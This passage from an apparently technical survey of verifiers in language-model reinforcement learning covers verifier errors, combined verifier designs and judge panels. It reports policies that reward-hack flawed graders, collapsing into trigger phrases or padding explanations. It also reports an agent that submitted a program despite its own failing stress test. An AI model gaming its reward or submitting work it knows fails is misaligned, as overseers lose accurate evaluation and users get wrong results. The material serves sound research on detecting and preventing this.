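| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A trigger that tends to come with correct answers spreads and makes learning level off. One that comes with wrong answers causes a collapse if it is common at the start, but if it is rare, the policy tends to drop it before it spreads. The policy trained with the trigger "Reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, ended up repeating the prompt without answering.

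A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers at first can still produce worse policies. This happened when the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer instead of both. The one-sided tolerance apparently led the policies to overestimate or underestimate.

Using the perfect grader on one step in ten was enough for the policy to improve late instead of plateauing. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect grader on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

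Egashira and colleagues planted these flaws, but Gupta and Joshi found similar results with existing flaws. One language-model judge tended to accept answers that began like a chain of reasoning. After they trained a policy against it, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate, which explains some apparent contradictions. Plesner and colleagues found an imperfect verifier good enough when they reversed rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang found noisy data destructive when the wrong labels were the model's own mistakes. The leaky unit tests in Zhang's experiment made a third kind of error, which was systematic but which the policy did not learn to exploit. Their $J$ was positive,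 and wrong programs did not become more common. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that wrong programs should eventually disappear in this case, but not every model had stopped producing them.

### Training with an exact measure of the damage

In most studies of reward hacking, the "true" reward comes from another model or a larger set of tests. Arunkumar and colleagues found a task where a program can compute it exactly, even when grading the reasons given for an answer. An access policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. A language model has to explain the decision by naming the features that matter. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out which features a decision depends on. The true reward is high if the explanation names those features and no others.

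Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps with either the exact reward or a degraded version of it. The true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Reward in training | True reward afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Whether the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
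| Whether the important features are named | 0.692 |
| Whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Exact, but with one rule of the access policy missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| A language model reads which features are named | 0.865 |

The second and third rewards don't penalise irrelevant features, so the policy learned to name almost everything. One late explanation named eight features when only three decided the outcome. Rewarding only the decision also failed, because nearly every output had the right decision. The rewards in a group were therefore usually the same, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

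The missing rule did little harm because the verifier still ranked most explanations correctly. The language model did no harm, although it was used in only one run. In both cases, errors in the level of the reward mattered little because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

This suggests testing a verifier's ranking before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues define the selection error $s$ as the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. With $u$ for the share of training steps in which the rewards differ within a group, the loss of true reward in their first set of runs was roughly

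$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

with $\beta = 1.81$ for verifiers that tend to score too high and 0.77 for those that tend to score too low. With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.6$, the predicted damage is 0.22 for a generous verifier and 0.09 for a harsh one.

When the experiments were repeated with different software and a second model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, generous verifiers again did more harm than less generous ones with the same selection error, but the amount of harm changed. The reward that ignored irrelevant features did 0.017 to 0.096 of damage, compared with 0.218 in the first experiments. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trained parameters did not explain the change.

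The test is also limited in practice, because measuring $s$ requires examples with known true rewards, and these must include the trick the policy will later discover. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations in their examples. A developer who had not thought of padding might have left them out and rated the same verifier highly.

### Qwen models and mathematics

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and the policies rarely have more than 32 billion parameters. Some Qwen models may have memorised popular benchmarks, possibly including MATH-500 and AIME 2024, two of the six that Huang and colleagues use. Comparisons between verifiers are more reliable than absolute scores here because every run starts from the same model, but memorised answers could still hide real differences.

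Other models do not always behave like Qwen. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers first trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked. Egashira and colleagues found the same three outcomes in OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, so their result is among those that depend less on Qwen.

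More capable policies may also find verifier flaws that weaker ones miss, so a verifier that was safe with a 7-billion-parameter policy may fail with a much stronger one. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini more preparatory training on the task, the damage from the same verifier rose from 0.017, which was within the margin of error, to 0.087.

Defences are even less well tested. Only seven of the surveyed studies tried a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used a single task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on verifier errors in long agent tasks. Their search ended in September 2026, a month before *Arctic-SWE* compared loose and strengthened tests on such tasks.

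## Verifiers that combine types, and other ways to classify them

Every type of verifier has weaknesses, so developers often combine several types, using one for cases that another handles badly. The systems below, all from 2026, combine verifiers in four ways, and most fit several rows of the nine-type table.

### A rule first, then a judge

*SearchArt* (2026), from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes a 27-billion-parameter agent trained to answer questions by searching the web. A rule first compares the agent's answer with a reference, for example by exact match or numerical value. If they match, the reward is 1. If the rule cannot decide, a language model compares the two answers and returns a score from 0 to 1. This typically happens when the answer is a paraphrase, uses another name for the same thing, or is in another language.

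The rule never gives a 0, so only the judge can reject an answer. *TinyV* and the hybrid of Huang and colleagues work similarly, but their back-up models return yes or no. When the judge gives a score instead, a correct answer can earn less because of its wording. For example, if the reference is "Marie Curie" and the judge gives "Maria Skłodowska" 0.9, training slightly favours the exact match.

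The judge's mistakes directly affect the reward, so the team also runs an automated auditor with a written list of known reward-hacking tricks. After each experiment, the team adds new tricks to the list. It keeps the update only if, among other conditions, the auditor catches at least 95% of the reward hacking in a test suite and flags fewer than 5% of normal trajectories.

### A cheap score first, then a costly check

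A reward model's score is often much cheaper than a long test suite. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out when the costly check is worth paying for. Let $c_{\text{rew}}$ be the cost of generating and scoring one sample, $c_{\text{ver}}$ the cost of one check, and $h(r)$ the chance that a sample with the score $r$ passes. The cheapest strategy is to check a sample only if $h(r)$ is above a threshold $\tau$, which solves

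$$c_{\text{ver}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{h(R)-\tau,\,0\}\right] = \tau\,c_{\text{rew}}$$

The expected cost of finding a sample that passes is then $c_{\text{ver}}/\tau$. Suppose sampling costs 1 and checking costs 10. Half of the samples get a high score and pass 40% of the time, and the others get a low score and pass 10% of the time. The threshold $\tau$ is 1/3, so the system should check only the high-scoring samples, at an expected cost of 30, compared with 44 if it checked every sample.

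In practice nobody knows $h$. The algorithm ADAP therefore starts with a few samples, checks those with the highest scores, and then generates and checks more until one passes. It requires only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. Dughmi and colleagues prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times the minimum, a very loose guarantee.

The experiments are more encouraging. On 83 programming problems, ADAP used about four times the budget of a strategy set in hindsight to the number of samples and checks each problem needed. With the same average budget as ADAP, a strategy that used a fixed number of samples and checks succeeded 88.0% of the time on these problems and 74.4% of the time on 27 maths problems. ADAP always succeeded, but only because the researchers had removed every problem without a correct sample. The "costly" check in maths was a comparison with an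 answer key, which takes almost no compute in practice.

In this design, an inaccurate score wastes money but cannot make an output pass the final check. However, ADAP keeps trying programs until one passes, so a test suite that misses some errors is more likely to accept a wrong program.

### Programs that a language model writes

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) has a language model write the rules. The model is given outputs labelled right or wrong and writes several small sets of checks in Python. The software then improves these sets over 20 rounds. In each round, it picks a promising set, the model diagnoses outputs that the set misjudged, and a second call to the model adds, changes or removes checks. The final sets contain one to six functions.

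Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured the checks by F1, a single number that combines precision and recall. On a benchmark of function calls, the search raised the F1 of GPT-5.4's checks from 30.1 to 85.1. On programming problems, Claude Haiku 4.5's checks stayed at 37.8. These figures are optimistic because they come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search. On function calls by a different model, GPT-5.4's final checks scored 49.7, the same as its first attempt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's improved from 23.7 to 74.3.

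The search fits these checks to labelled examples, and they can overfit just as a trained model can. They would count as rule-based in the nine-type table, with no extra training. The table has no entry for program-based verifiers that need something very like training.

### Agents that run their own checks

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check maths solutions over several turns. The model plans which steps to check, can run Python to test calculations, and gives a final verdict of "True" or "False". One pass works forwards from the problem, and another starts from the answer and checks whether it meets the problem's conditions.

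In best-of-128 selection on MATH-500, this verifier reached 79.0%, compared with 53.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. However, an ordinary reasoning model of the same size and family as the verifier reached 72.4%, so the agents and their training account for less than half of the lead. The verifier also took 323 seconds per verification, compared with 119 for the base model.

An agent that works on a computer produces files, and its log may not show whether they are correct. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore inspects the files as well as the log. It uses language models in six separate roles, without extra training, but only a fixed program can give a verdict.

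1. **Claims.** A language model rewrites the run as a graph of claims, in which some claims depend on others. Software adds the tool calls from the log. The final claim is that the delivered result is correct. The model writes its claims before any check runs, so it cannot adapt them to the results.
2. **Required checks.** Each claim gets a list of conditions that should together establish it. For the final claim, a language model derives them from the task description and basic information about the files before the run. It never sees the agent's own account, so the agent cannot lower the standard. A critic then looks for a case where every condition holds but the claim is false, or where the claim is true but a condition fails.
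3. **Evidence.** One role proposes a test for each condition, another runs it, and a third reviews the result. A crash or time-out never counts as a pass. If a condition concerns the delivered files, the agent's log cannot settle it.
4. **Verdict.** The fixed program returns "verified" if all the conditions for the final claim hold on conclusive evidence, and "supported" if they hold but some of the evidence is limited. "Partial" means that some checks were impossible and the rest succeeded. "Refuted" requires conclusive evidence against a mandatory condition. Everything else is "unverified".

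For the function `minutes_between`, the critic might point out that none of the conditions covers an interval across midnight. The system would then add that condition, and running the function on the times 23:50 and 00:10 would show that it is incorrect.

#### The Terminal-Bench comparison

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded runs per task. The choice of run matters for only 36 tasks, because on each of the others the five runs either all passed or all failed. Sun and colleagues compared the system with LLM-as-a-Verifier, the scoring method of Kwok and colleagues.

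| Verifier | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, written scores, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, token probabilities, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 78 | About 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect choice | 86 | 36 |

The six-task lead is over a version that uses the same underlying model without the token probabilities central to LLM-as-a-Verifier. The lead over the version with them is only about two tasks. The scoring may also be generous, because a task counts in full even when a successful run ties with a failed one for first place. A user picking between those two at random would be right only half the time.

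The certificates, which record every claim, check and piece of evidence, show the causes of the six misses. In two tasks, the verifier used the agent's own output as the standard of correctness and so approved a failed run. In two others, it interpreted a requirement too literally and refuted the only successful run. In the remaining two, it could not run the decisive checks. Using a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, corrected some errors in selected tasks, but mistakes of the first two kinds persisted.

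The verifier also found an error that the benchmark had missed. An agent had to write a program that finds the dominant eigenvector of a small matrix faster than a standard library. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a matrix with entries of very different magnitudes for which rounding made the program's answer wrong. The benchmark's correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, although it may be a bug. The agent's own stress test had revealed a similar failure, but the agent submitted the program anyway. Since the comparison above treats the benchmark's tests as correct, refuting this program could only lower the verifier's score.

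The system can also check an agent's claims while the agent is still working and send back counterexamples. This raised the number of solved tasks from 63 to 73 out of 87 on Terminal-Bench, from 8 to 11 out of 12 on FrontierMath, and from 37 to 45 out of 50 on CyberGym, a security benchmark. Each task had only one run with the verifier and one without. Runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and the agent working alone did not get equivalent computation, so some of the gain may come from the added computation rather than the checking.

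The next table applies the four dimensions to all five systems.

| System | Types combined | Form | Granularity | Source | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchArt | Golden annotation, rule, language model | Binary, then score | Full trajectory | Program, then model | No |
| ADAP | Reward model, then answer key or unit tests | Score, then binary | Full trajectory | Model, then program | Only the reward model |
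| AutoPyVerifier | Rules | Binary | Full trajectory | Program written by a model | Fitted to labelled outputs |
| AgentV-RL | Language model, code interpreter | Binary, score, text | Thought step, full trajectory | Both | Yes |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | Language model, code interpreter, rules, other tools | Five verdicts, text | Claim, delivered result | Both | No |

The entries do not show the order of the checks or which component's result is final. If a developer reversed SearchArt's order and let the rule reject answers that the judge had accepted, the types would be the same but the errors would be quite different.

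### Many weak verifiers

Combining many weak verifiers, as *Search, Verify and Feedback* recommends, works well if their mistakes are independent. If three independent verifiers are each right 80% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If the three verifiers always err together, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. If every mistake is shared by exactly two of them, the majority's accuracy falls to 70%.

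Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent language-model judges really are. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three of the datasets test reasoning about short texts, for example whether one sentence follows from another, and have 100 human labels per item. The fourth is RewardBench. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the number of independent votes the panel is worth is

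$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

On MNLI, one of the text datasets, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The last column of the next table gives the accuracy that Kohli predicts for independent judges with the same error rates, after allowing for the difficulty of the items.

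| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Using models from different companies did little to make the judges' errors less correlated. The most strongly correlated pair on MNLI was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason first made their errors more alike.

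Some of these errors may not be real, because the most common human label on an ambiguous item is not necessarily correct, and judges that share a reasonable reading will appear to err together. But on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. A developer also needs labelled data to identify the best single judge.

Giving better judges more weight did little to improve Kohli's panel. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from weighting. Its method, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. Weaver converts their scores into yes-or-no votes, discards poor verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest mainly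 from how often they agree. It needs labels for only about 1% of the data.

If $Y=1$ means that an answer is correct and $S_i$ is the vote of verifier $i$, Weaver estimates

$$P(Y=1 \mid S_1,\dots,S_m) = \frac{P(Y=1)\prod_i P(S_i \mid Y=1)}{P(S_1,\dots,S_m)}$$

Suppose half of all answers are correct. Verifier A accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, while B and C each accept 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. A majority vote rejects an answer that only A accepts, but the formula gives that answer a 74% chance of being correct, because A's vote is much more informative.

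Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the verifiers' votes are independent once we know whether the answer is correct. If they are not, the formula can give a probability far too close to 0% or 100%. A's acceptance alone gives a probability of 82%. If the panel also contained an exact copy of A, the formula would count the same evidence twice and give 95%.

Given 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver chose a correct one 87.7% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. A majority vote reached 72.2% and an unweighted average of ten reward models reached 69.1%. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 91.9%. Weaver also used more verifiers than the unweighted average did, so weighting alone does not explain its 18.6-point lead. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared methods using all 33 verifiers, weights learned from the full set of labels added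 7.8 points on average.

Weighting probably helped more here because the verifiers' individual success rates differed by up to 37.5 points, whereas Kohli's judges had similar error rates. Weaver's gains also shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers, which they attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard examples. Running 33 verifiers takes a lot of computation, so they trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using 0.03% of the computation for verification.

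### Two other classifications

In their survey, V and colleagues group 42 methods mainly by how developers build and train the verifier. The main groups are heuristic verifiers, which use hand-written rules, and the discriminative and generative verifiers described earlier. Other groups cover symbolic verifiers, which use logic or programs, and verifiers based on reasoning models. The survey also marks whether each method checks outcomes, steps or both.

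This classification separates verifiers that the nine-type table groups together under "Yes" for extra training. Lightman and colleagues' PRM learned from human step labels and Math-Shepherd from repeated completions, but the table gives both the same entries. Huang and colleagues' tests with worthless answers showed that the difference between discriminative and generative verifiers also matters in practice.

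The groups overlap, however. *J1* is in the reasoning group, but its training includes reinforcement learning, which defines another group. The survey puts FoVer in the symbolic group because formal tools label its training data, but the finished verifier is a PRM without the formal guarantees that the survey associates with symbolic verifiers. The survey covers only verifiers used to improve answers after training, and it has no separate groups for answer keys, search engines or knowledge graphs.

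Gupta and Joshi instead classify verifiers by what they compare an output with. Answer checkers compare it with a reference answer, and execution-based checkers run it against tests or in a proof checker. Model-based verifiers use a language model to judge it, usually against a reference. Another group contains rewards that lack either a trusted reference or a separate checker, such as a majority vote among the policy's own answers.

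This classification avoids the overlap between golden annotations and rule-based checks, because an answer checker includes both. It also gives a useful first guess about errors, since answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while tests and language models tend to accept wrong ones. In one study of SWE-bench Verified that Gupta and Joshi describe, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

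It is only a first guess, since one reward model in their survey, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its group. The errors can also change with the policy. One verifier without a reference caught 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% after the policy became stronger.

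The next table places some verifiers from earlier sections in all three classifications. If a survey does not list a verifier, the table gives the closest group.

| Verifier | Nine-type table | V and colleagues | Gupta and Joshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Golden annotation, rule-based | Heuristic | Answer checker |
| Unit tests | Code interpreter | Heuristic | Execution-based |
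| Lightman and colleagues' PRM | PRM | Discriminative, steps | Model-based |
| InstructGPT's reward model | ORM | Discriminative, outcomes | Outside the scope |
| Wikidata lookup in KGR | Knowledge graph | None | None |

Gupta and Joshi's groups do not separate verifiers that output scores from those that output text, or verifiers that rate steps from those that rate whole answers, so a PRM and a judge that writes critiques fall into the same group. Their survey also mostly leaves out reward models trained on human preferences, and a verifier that checks claims against web pages does not clearly fit any of its groups.
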